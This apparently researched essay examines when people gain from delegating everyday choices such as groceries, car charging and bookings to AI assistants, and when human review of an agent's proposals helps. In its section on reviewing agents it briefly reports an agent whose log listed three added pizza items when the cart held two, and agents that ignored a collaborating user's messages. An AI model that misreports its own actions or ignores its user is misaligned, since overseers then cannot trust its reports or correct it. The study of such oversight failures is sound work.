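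The imperfect label helped people avoid bad systems enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones, but it didn't make people delegate more often. Another group saw exactly which system was good when the other nine were bad. They still delegated only about 58% of their decisions, and earned around 20% less than if they had always used the good one.

The experiment was harder than real life in one respect, because the systems changed after every round. A household can keep the same assistant for a year and form an opinion of it, at least until the provider updates the model. Erlei and colleagues also fixed the price of delegating, so they couldn't observe good providers leaving the market.

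### When every car starts charging at ten

An assistant can serve its user perfectly and still cause problems for others. Suppose ten neighbours each need to add 21 kilowatt-hours to their electric cars overnight, using chargers that draw 7 kilowatts. Electricity is cheap from 10 pm to 6 am. If every assistant starts charging at 10 pm, the cars together draw 70 kilowatts for three hours and then nothing. If the cars take turns, with at most four charging at once, the peak is 28 kilowatts and all of them are still ready by 6 am.

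Bailey and colleagues tested two charging arrangements on 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. One group earned 3.5 Canadian cents for every kilowatt-hour they charged at home during cheap hours. A second group earned the same amount for all home charging but let an app choose when to charge, based on the departure time they had set. A control group kept paying a flat price. Few of the cars were kept near each other, so the researchers grouped them in tens and calculated what would have happened if each group had shared a transformer, the equipment that connects a small cluster of homes to the grid.

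Cheap hours moved charging out of the early evening, as intended, but they also made many cars charge together late at night. The highest demand on a typical transformer was 24% above the control group's in the group that followed prices, and 17% below it in the centrally managed group. Overloading during expensive hours fell by about two-thirds in both groups. During cheap hours, it more than doubled in the group that followed prices but didn't increase in the managed one.

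Bailey and colleagues expect prices that change every hour to make the overload worse, because even more cars would charge in the few cheapest hours. Prices could prevent the overload only if they differed between households, which few customers would accept.

The managed drivers used software that partly served the electricity company's interests. This did them little harm, because the app was still designed to have each car ready on time. They overrode the app in fewer than 1% of sessions. However, 20 of the 70 managed cars left the experiment, compared with 9 of the 70 that followed prices. Nine of the 20 had lost their connection because of a password problem, but some of their owners may not have cared enough to fix it. Real neighbours may keep more similar hours than these drivers did, which would increase overloading whether or not electricity was cheaper at certain hours.

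### Cheaper searching and more of it

The same problem can arise in any market where assistants make it easy to do something that takes up other people's time or capacity. Shahidi and colleagues start with the benefits. Agents can do much of the work of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them at very little cost, which reduces what economists call transaction costs. Firms that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers choose the wrong contract for their usage, would then earn less from those mistakes. Manufacturers would have more reason to improve their products and less to spend money on persuasion.

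Because the internet made searching easier, many economists expected shops to end up charging nearly the same price for the same product, but large differences remain. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond to agents with "price obfuscation", making prices harder to compare. A hotel could advertise a $90 room and reveal a $35 cleaning fee only on the last page of the booking. An agent that opens every page would find the fee, but the coffee experiment by Wadi and Ma suggests that some agents might miss it, since agents skipped important details when looking them up had a cost. Better matching can also keep prices high. If an agent finds the one tent that suits a family, the tent's maker faces less competition from other tents.

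Congestion arises because an agent's requests take its user almost no effort but still take up someone else's time. Job applications are an early example. In an earlier draft of the chapter, Shahidi and colleagues note that many firms report receiving several times more applications than in previous years. It makes sense for each applicant to send another application, but the employer has more to read and may find it harder to pick out the right candidate.

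The same could happen with household repairs. Suppose ten plumbers would each quote between $200 and $300 for a job, with every price equally likely. Preparing a quote takes a plumber 20 minutes, worth $20. Asking for one takes a household ten minutes, worth $3. The average lowest price after *n* quotes is $200 + $100/(*n* + 1), so a fifth quote saves $3.33 on average and a sixth saves $2.38. A household that asks for itself therefore stops after five quotes.

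An agent asks all ten plumbers for quotes. The household saves $15 worth of time and gets a price about $7.60 lower, so it appears to gain nearly $23. But the plumbers now spend $200 worth of time on quotes for each job instead of $100. If every household uses an agent and plumbers pass the extra $100 on in their prices, each household ends up about $77 worse off than before. No household can prevent this by asking for fewer quotes, because one household's requests barely affect what plumbers charge.

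Software could help plumbers prepare quotes with less work, and then the extra requests would do little harm. Where quotes still take a person's time, Shahidi and colleagues suggest charging the sender part of the cost. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. If plumbers charged $4 for a quote, an agent acting in its user's interest would stop after four quotes.

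## What do people give up when they stop choosing?

Some people prefer to make a choice themselves even when somebody else would choose just as well. The formula for net value already allows for shoppers who enjoy planning meals, but someone may find the planning dull and still want to be the one who decides. A complete comparison needs another term for that:

*N* = *V* − *A* − *F* − *I* − *E* + *C*

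*C* is the value a person gets from deciding, apart from the result. It is zero when the person delegates fully. Otherwise, it is positive for someone who likes to decide and negative for someone who would rather not. Choosing may also teach people what they like and help them stay able to judge an assistant's work. Those benefits appear only in later choices, so they don't show up in a comparison of a single week's shopping.

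### Paying to stay in charge

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measures *C* with a two-player game. In one version, a project gives each player 260 points if it succeeds and 100 if it fails. Whoever holds the right to decide picks an effort level *e* from 0 to 100, which is also the percentage chance of success. Only that player loses points for the effort, *e*²/100 of them. The first player starts with the right to decide and states the lowest effort the second player would have to make for the first to hand it over.

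A first player who keeps the right to decide does best with an effort of 80, which costs 64 points and leaves an average of 164. If the second player decides, the first pays nothing for effort, so an effort of only 40 gives the first player the same average. A first player who cares only about average winnings should therefore require an effort of 40 from the second player before handing over the decision. One who insists on 60 will turn down offers worth up to about 196 points to keep a decision worth 164, giving up as much as 20% of the decision's value for control.

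A dislike of risk could also lead people to set their minimum too high or too low. Bartling and colleagues therefore showed the same people the same gambles later, with no decision attached, and asked for the smallest certain sum they would accept instead. On average, people valued the gamble they would have faced after delegating more than the one they would have faced after deciding for themselves, although their own minimum implied that the two were equally good. The difference is the intrinsic value of the decision right. In *Taking a Load Off*, Korting (2019) puts this value at 18% to 26% in the versions where the two players had no conflict of interest.

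Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment and found no significant difference from the original results. They also had pairs of people decide together. Pairs who agreed easily often put no measurable value on keeping the decision, while pairs who argued valued it about twice as much as individuals did. Couples who argue about shopping might therefore be the least willing to delegate it, though the pairs in the experiment had only just met through an online chat.

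In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked how likely they thought each was to succeed. To maximize their expected earnings given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the 56.4% is based on participants' own estimates, including any that were inflated. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

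*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) measured how much 1,422 people would pay to pick between two lotteries themselves instead of leaving the choice to a stranger. Each participant considered their two lotteries equally good, so it made no practical difference who picked. Participants would pay an average of 5% of the lottery's expected value, or less than seven pence, but this average hides opposite preferences. The 53.8% who would pay to choose would give up 14% on average, while the 27.1% who would pay to avoid choosing would give up 9%. The rest were indifferent.

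A love of autonomy may not explain all of this. Freundt and colleagues point out that some people may dislike leaving the outcome to chance, and a stranger's pick may have seemed random to them.

### Does the premium apply to detergent?

Even a modest premium on deciding for oneself would change the result for the grocery shopper in the first example. Using the assistant left the shopper $1.88 a week better off, on groceries worth $30 more to them than their price. If the shopper valued deciding at 5% of that $30, the advantage would shrink to 38 cents. At 8%, ordering without the assistant would be better. A shopper who would instead pay 9% to avoid choosing would gain another $2.70 a week by delegating.

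These figures hold only if a percentage measured in a laboratory also applies to groceries. Korting's experiment more closely resembles household choices, because it imitates contracts that let an electricity company switch off a customer's air conditioner when power is short. Participants, 180 of them students at Cornell University, searched for hidden words at $1 a word. They had 30 seconds and could buy another 30. Under some contracts the extra time cost $1.25, but there was a 20% chance that they couldn't buy it. Korting asked what fixed price they would accept to avoid that risk.

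For someone who values the extra time at $3, the right offer is 0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $3, or $1.60. Participants offered 9% to 32% more than such calculations predict, or $1.74 to $2.11 in this example. The premium grew almost in proportion to the stakes. Participants' explanations suggest that they overestimated how much the option to buy time would earn them. If so, some of the premium is a mistake about money and shouldn't be counted in *C*.

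If the premium is proportional to what is at stake, it should be tiny for charging times, which matter little to most drivers. A premium that small could hardly explain why so few Californian drivers let an app manage their charging, even for $40 a month.

The premium is likely to be smaller at home for other reasons too. Shoppers have to find time to choose every week, whereas laboratory participants have already set it aside. Someone who has bought the same detergent for ten years may no longer feel they are deciding anything. Users of a fully delegated service can usually override it, while Korting's participants lost the option completely.

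People may also mind less when a machine, rather than a person, decides for them. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, the average premium halved when a coin toss replaced the stranger. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), people could delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI agent or to another person. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but were more willing to delegate to the AI.

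### What people say they would hand over

People are similarly reluctant to let an AI bargain for them. In a negotiation experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and 19% preferred one that negotiated for them, although the AI that negotiated produced the largest gains. Those who chose the adviser often said they wanted to stay in control. Some may also have doubted that the AI would do better alone, and might have changed their minds if they had seen its results.

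The broadest evidence on everyday tasks comes from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 289 American adults who had already used AI. It covered 45 possible uses of AI in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, such as booking travel or adjusting the heating and lights at home. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (everything).

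| Area | Average answer (0 to 4) | Wanted AI to do everything | Median payment per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% | $3 |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% | $5 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% | $5 |
| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% | $8.99 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% | $5 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10.0% | $2 |

People said they would pay 2.09 to automate a single household task, which put household tasks in the middle of the areas. Travel was the area they most wanted to hand over but among those they would pay least for, so wanting help with a task is different from valuing it highly.

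People who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI did a task wanted slightly less automation. After adjusting for other answers, someone who was extremely worried wanted about 0.3 points less than someone who wasn't worried at all. One extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with wanting almost 0.5 points more automation. Because people answered all these questions together, the survey can't establish that trust makes them want to delegate. They may also report more trust in an AI because they want to be rid of the task.

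Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while a person keeps some say, up to making the final decision. One participant wanted an AI to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The written answers support this conclusion only in part. About 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, with some asking for both, but only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override. Because the question was about how the AI should do the task rather than who should make the final decision, others may have assumed they would keep that authority. People who wanted no AI involvement didn't get the question.

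A survey of this kind records how people feel about an imagined assistant, before they have had to approve thirty groceries or return the wrong television. Someone who asks for the final say may be approving purchases without checking them a month later, and a friend saving £340 on charging may change the mind of someone who refuses to delegate. The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, since more than half used language models every day. Most importantly, their answers don't show whether they would be better off with the arrangement they prefer.

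### Learning what one likes

People learn what they like partly by choosing. Someone might find out that they like dark roast by buying it once, perhaps because the usual bag had sold out. *Autonomy by Design* distinguishes between the skill to make informed judgements and the ability to form preferences that are really one's own, and argues that AI support can affect both within a particular field. Its cases come from medicine, finance and education, but people also form their own preferences when they make everyday choices such as which coffee to buy.

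An assistant that picks the best expected match every week will never try an unfamiliar product that is worse on average, even when trying it would benefit the household over a year. Suppose a household's usual coffee is worth $2 a week more than its price, while an unfamiliar one has a 20% chance of being worth $3 more than its price and an 80% chance of being worth $1 more. Trying the unfamiliar coffee for a week costs the household 60 cents on average. If it turns out better, the household can switch and gain $1 a week for the other 51 weeks of the year, so the chance of finding a new favourite is worth $10.20.

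This is more an argument against a short-sighted assistant than against delegation. The household could tell the assistant to send one unfamiliar coffee a month, and would probably try more coffees that way than it does now. But someone would still have to taste each coffee and tell the assistant what they thought of it. Past choices were also one of the best guides to a person's tastes in the lottery experiment described earlier. If the assistant makes all the choices, its record of what the household wants will gradually fill with its own guesses.

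People have little left to learn from many everyday choices. A driver deciding when to charge the car for the three-hundredth time learns nothing new about themselves. Learning matters more when tastes are still forming, as with a teenager buying clothes or someone who has just started to cook.

### Losing the skill to check

Choosing also gives people practice, some of which they need to supervise an assistant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that relying on agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The idea goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system does, the less its operator practises and knows about what is going on, so the operator is least prepared to step in when the system fails.

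Mitchell and colleagues expect several effects of AI agents to reinforce each other. Agents produce more material than a user can follow, and frequent requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. Users then fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing or assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. If developers train later models on these careless approvals, those models may learn the mistakes that users let through.

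This position paper argues from other people's research and includes no measurements of its own. Much of that research concerns programmers and other professionals, and some of it is indirect. For example, one study the paper cites found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain activity during a task isn't a measure of skill.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied bowel examinations by experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients could account for some of the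 fall.

Forgetting prices is less serious than losing the ability to spot a tumour, but a household that hasn't shopped for a year may not notice that it is paying $9 for a bag of coffee that sells for $7 elsewhere. Knowing prices is its main protection against an assistant that steers its choices. Doing one weekly order by hand would refresh most of that knowledge. Knowing how to program a thermostat is hardly worth preserving if the software does it reliably.

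### Choosing not to choose

In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who delegate keep their autonomy, because deciding to leave a choice to someone else is itself an exercise of it. People may delegate because they lack information, don't trust their own judgement or would rather think about something else. Sunstein considers forcing them to choose a form of paternalism, because it overrides what they want. His argument applies to the 27.1% in the lottery experiment who would pay to avoid choosing.

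Sunstein also stresses that attention is limited, so a person who uses less of it on small choices has more for important ones. The grocery shopper who delegates saves 35 minutes a week, or about 30 hours a year. Comparing health plans would take a fraction of that time and could save hundreds of dollars. The shopper may instead spend the 30 hours watching videos. That is also their choice, but the argument that delegating frees attention for more important decisions would then no longer apply.

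The reply works best for someone who chose to delegate, knows roughly what the assistant does and can take the decision back, such as a driver who compares tariffs and joins a managed one. It is harder to apply to a driver whom a regulator enrols by default and who never notices, because that driver never chose to delegate. Even a deliberate decision to delegate can become outdated. The household that handed over its shopping two years ago may now have a new baby, a smaller income and an assistant running on a different model, but it will reconsider only if something prompts it to.

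## Does a person who reviews the assistant's choices improve the result?

Suppose an assistant proposes a week's grocery order and the shopper makes two changes before approving it. The shopper improves the order by adding a cake for a birthday the assistant didn't know about, but makes it slightly worse by replacing the store-brand rice with one that costs $2 more and tastes the same. The shopper also fails to notice that the order includes twelve kilos of onions instead of twelve onions.

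Review improves the result only if the reviewer fixes more choices than they spoil. If an assistant gets 90 choices out of 100 right, a reviewer who fixes five of the ten mistakes but spoils nine of the 90 good choices leaves 86 right. A more accurate assistant gives the reviewer fewer mistakes to fix and more good choices to spoil.

### Facts that only the user has

An assistant often can't do a task properly without a fact that only its user knows. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 516 such tasks in simulated versions of nine popular apps, including Amazon and Spotify. They took tasks that an agent could complete alone and changed them so that it needed to consult the user. For example, "return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15" became "return the shirt I bought last week", for a user who had bought several. In other tasks, the item was out of stock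 and the user had an alternative in mind, or the price had jumped and the agent needed to ask before paying. Another AI model played the user and revealed the missing facts only if the agent asked for them.

The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. An agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. When the researchers gave it the missing facts, it completed 78.1%, which eliminated about 60% of its failures. Chen and colleagues designed every task to require the user's help, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary grocery order would.

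Agents rarely ask for such facts. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a test using professional desktop software, two models did best when the user gave them a specific correction and worst when they had to ask about an unclear goal. They tended to stick with their first guess. This is a good argument for approval, because a user who sees the proposal can correct the guess even if the agent never asks.

### Compared with the better of the two

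*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, the AI provided input and the person made the final decision, much as a user does when considering an assistant's advice or approving its choices.

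To compare such different experiments, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores being compared against follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average combined score at about their 41st percentile.

| People and AI together, compared with | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
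| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, on decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, on creating something open-ended | +0.19 (could be chance) |

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The result depended heavily on whether that was the person or the AI. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, and people with the AI 69%, four percentage points less than the AI alone. With birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when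 to trust the AI.

Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, because a user usually doesn't know beforehand which will do better. Someone unsure whether they or the software is better at spotting fake reviews might be content with 69%, which is much closer to the better score (73%) than to the worse one (55%).

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI, such as language models. They used AI agents to search for the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

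The new analysis also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The earlier one included only three such experiments, too few to tell whether dividing the work helped. Explanations from the AI were linked to larger gains over people alone, although they made no clear difference in the earlier analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in further experiments, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so some errors by the AI agents may remain.

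### Editing plans that were already good

An average can hide opposite effects on different tasks. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in areas such as finance and travel. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

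| Share of correct results | No involvement | Could edit the plan | Could correct actions | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Flawed plan that made the agent miss a transaction | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Good plan that the agent usually carried out well | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Good plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

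The differences in the top row are small enough to be due to chance. On single tasks, however, editing the plan prevented a few wrong results but caused more. Correcting the agent's actions helped most with the itinerary, where participants could compare the agent's choice with the task description.

People were also bad at telling which plans needed editing. Three of the six plans had flaws, yet between 79% and 90% of the participants who couldn't change anything trusted each flawed plan. Being involved also took more mental effort. Today's agents probably write better plans than one from early 2025, so users would have fewer flaws to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse.

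### A bargaining game with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* compares several ways of sharing a decision with the same AI. In its experiment, 243 people bargained in groups of three over chips of different colours. The researchers privately told each player how much each colour was worth to that player. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players earned a bonus based on how much their chips had gained in value.

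Suppose a green chip is worth 90 cents to Ann and 30 cents to Ben, and a red chip is worth 50 cents to both. If Ann gives Ben a red chip for a green one, she gains 40 cents and he gains 20. Swapping five for five would gain each of them five times as much. People tend to propose small, even swaps, so they miss some of the possible gains.

Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each:

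- The adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could play any turn without help. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain.

| Help available | Change in the group's gain (percentage points of the maximum) | Joint gain per trade proposed with AI | Joint gain per trade proposed without AI | Players who would choose it again |
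|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 | 3.20 | 2.68 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 2.90 | 2.75 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 19% |

The remaining 21% would rather play without any AI, though the instructions hadn't mentioned that it bargained better than people do.

The evidence for the delegate's advantage is only suggestive. The advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help, and the comparison group came from the earlier experiment. The total of about 62% is also slightly higher than the 59.5% the AI achieved in simulations when it played all three seats, even though players let the delegate make only about half of their proposals. Luck may therefore explain some of the advantage.

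The researchers attribute the difference between the delegate and the other two to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the proposals they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% of coached players changed their own proposal after reading the comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first answer 96% of the time.

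This explanation is incomplete, though. Trades that players proposed with the adviser's help created almost as much value as the delegate's, and there were about as many of them. The gap was larger for trades that players proposed alone, which created much more value in games with the delegate. Perhaps the delegate's bold offers encouraged other players to be bolder, or left them with better chips to trade.

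Even players who never let the delegate make a proposal seemed to benefit, gaining 21.6% more than players in the games without AI and slightly more than players who used the delegate. This result could also be chance. The non-users had chosen not to delegate, so they may have been better bargainers. Better offers alone probably don't explain the gain, because non-users in the adviser's games didn't benefit.

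Time pressure probably made review look worse than it would at home. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took more than ten seconds to answer, which left those using the adviser or the coach less time to consider its answer. A shopper at home can look over a basket for as long as they like.

### Chips and coffee

In a game like this, the researchers decide what everything is worth to each player, which economists call "induced values". This makes gains easy to measure, but it also removes preference error, because players have no tastes that the AI could misunderstand. The game can therefore show the harm that review does, but not its main benefit, which is changing the AI's proposal to fit what a person really wants.

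Some everyday choices resemble the chip game. Someone selling an old phone to a stranger mostly wants the highest price, and nearly everyone prefers the cheaper of two identical funds. In those cases, a cautious change to a good proposal probably just loses money. But a shopper who swaps one coffee for another may be correcting the assistant, and someone selling a phone might gladly take less from a neighbour. The players in the chip game, by contrast, bargained under names such as Bear and Bird and had no reason to expect to meet again.

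### Web agents that needed a person

People have made a much larger difference to agents that operate websites. In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that shows the agent's next step for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can take over at any point and later hand control back. The researchers tested it on 27 web tasks.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed correctly | Average steps by the person | Average steps in total |
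|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Person with a small Llama model | 81% | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person took only 15% of the steps, and the success rate almost doubled. With the small model, which completed 4% of the tasks alone, the person did nearly half the work, and the result was worse than if the person had worked alone.

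People mostly stepped in to make simple corrections when the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work or made an obvious mistake, such as clicking "Customers" to look for an order. These corrections didn't depend on personal taste, and anyone watching could have made them.

The number of steps understates the person's effort, because they also had to watch the agent's steps. Three of the researchers acted as the users, and they probably watched more closely than someone ordering detergent would. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and users would have fewer chances to help a newer agent that seldom gets stuck.

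Working with a person can also slow an agent down. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) reports that agents working with a simulated user produced better travel plans than agents working alone, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the collaborating agents finished fewer tasks within the 30-step limit, often because they ignored the user's messages. The quality comparison includes only finished tasks, so it may overstate the benefit of collaboration if these agents finished mainly the easier ones.

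### Mistakes that look fine

An order for 250 grams of coffee instead of 500 is harder to notice than a wrong click because it looks normal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find such mistakes, using programming tasks because the code is either right or wrong. Each of 36 participants worked with an agent on six tasks. In two of them, the code was wrong but passed the automatic checks, which the participants knew covered only the basics.

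Reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 code mistakes that the automatic checks had let through and missed the other 43. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

Participants' attention seemed to fade quickly. They fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop fits Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with regular AI users, one of whom described checking an AI's work closely at first and then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

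Knowing the subject helped reviewers, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes, while beginners fixed 17%. A shopper who knows what coffee usually costs probably has a similar advantage over one who has only practiced approving orders.

Approval habits look similar outside the laboratory. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about its coding agent, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve nearly all routine requests, reject whole plans far more often, and miss most of the harmful actions that an automated check catches.

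Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found the same difficulty with household tasks. They had 12 employees of a large technology company use a web agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

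In another study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method seemed reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A new group of 12 people judged 77% of answers correctly with the display and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it. A clearer display can therefore make people more confident in wrong answers without helping them notice the errors.

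People avoid manipulation by websites better when they supervise an agent than when they use the sites alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compares the two approaches across 16 kinds of manipulation. Supervisors did better against ten, equally well against four and worse against two. For example, 80% of them avoided unfavourable default settings, compared with 33% of people working alone. Supervisors avoided some manipulations by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, but this also left the task unfinished. They noticed fewer manipulations than people working alone because they concentrated on what the agent was doing. One participant said "I did not even see other ones" about the products the agent hadn't picked.

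### Review that adds information

A reviewer adds information by using something the assistant didn't. The shopper with the birthday cake knew about an event that wasn't in the assistant's records. Opening the cart to check its contents also adds information. Reading the assistant's explanation and deciding it sounds sensible mostly repeats the assistant's judgement, and it can't uncover a mistake that the explanation leaves out. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordered pizza with extras, and the agent's log listed three added items. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained two.

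An experiment with Microsoft's web agents suggests that giving a simulated user extra information can help more than giving it extra ability. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), agents built on GPT-4o correctly answered 30.3% of a set of difficult research questions on their own. They answered 42.6% correctly with a simulated user built on a more capable model, and 51.9% with one that was no more capable than the agents but had notes on how to solve each task.

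The agents asked the simulated user with notes for help in only 10% of tasks, but it also commented on their plans and gave the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agents had none. Real users rarely have a written solution, though many know something almost as useful, such as which shop stocked the item last time.

The insurance agents added information in this way when they considered a customer's wish to be treated at Kaiser Permanente. The thermostat owners did the same when they came home to a warm house and overrode the schedule.

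People don't always realise which facts about themselves matter. The aquarium's prices depended on the day of the visit and on whether the family lived in Washington State. Only the participants knew where the family lived, but just two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed it was outside the state. A direct question would have settled this in seconds. Several participants wanted more questions like this, preferably asked together so that the agent interrupted them only once.

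Dividing the work may also help, as it did in the newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The shopper could decide how many people to invite to dinner and what to cook, and let the assistant compare prices per kilo. Each would then handle the part they do better, and the shopper would have less reason to change the brand of rice the assistant chose.

The timing of the review also matters, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and a user who checks only at the end may have to start again. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time when people checked at intermediate points, chosen by a model to save time, than when they checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

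Another approach is to predict when the user will want to step in, and ask for input only then. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a version of the CowPilot extension that does this. Users rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original, although the agent doing the work was the same. These preliminary ratings measure how people felt about the agent. They are weak evidence that the tasks turned out better, since people in the coding experiments were confident about code that didn't work.

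## When is a human check worth its cost?

Approval takes some of the user's attention on every proposal, but it pays off only when the user stops a mistake. As an illustration, asking for approval is better than letting the assistant act alone when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *r* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *F*

On the left, *q* is the chance that a proposal is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong proposals that the user catches, and *L* is the loss avoided by each catch. On the right, *r* is the attention needed to review a proposal, *f* is the share of good proposals that the user wrongly rejects, and *F* is the loss from rejecting one.

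The two cases below use invented figures and value the user's time at $15 an hour, or 25 cents a minute.

| | Weekly grocery order | $600 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake (*q*) | 5% | 5% |
| Share of mistakes caught (*d*) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | $8 | $300 |
| **Return on the check** | **$0.20** | **$7.50** |
| Attention (*r*) | $0.25 (1 minute) | $0.75 (3 minutes) |
| Good proposals wrongly rejected | Not counted | $0.57 (2% of them, at $30 each) |
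| **Cost of the check** | **$0.25** | **$1.32** |

The shopper loses five cents by checking the groceries, and a little more if they sometimes swap a good item for a worse one, while the traveller gains about $6 by checking. Both assistants are wrong equally often and both users catch half of the mistakes, so the difference comes almost entirely from how much each mistake costs.

If a check takes one minute and the person never rejects a good proposal, requiring approval breaks even when a mistake costs $10. The purchase price is only a rough guide to what a mistake would cost. A $600 television that the shop will collect and refund can be a smaller risk than a nonrefundable $100 ticket.

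The condition leaves out the value some people place on having the final say. It also leaves out delay, which matters if the fare goes up while the assistant waits for an answer.

### What happens as assistants improve

If the assistant's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, checking the groceries returns 4 cents for 25 cents' worth of attention. Checking the flight is still barely worthwhile, since it returns $1.50 and takes three minutes, which cost $1.34 however good the assistant is. Below an error rate of about 0.9%, checking the flight is no longer worthwhile.

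The share of mistakes caught probably falls as well, because people who rarely see a mistake stop looking closely, as some of the programmers in the previous section did. For a traveller who catches only one mistake in ten, checking breaks even at an error rate of 4.4%.

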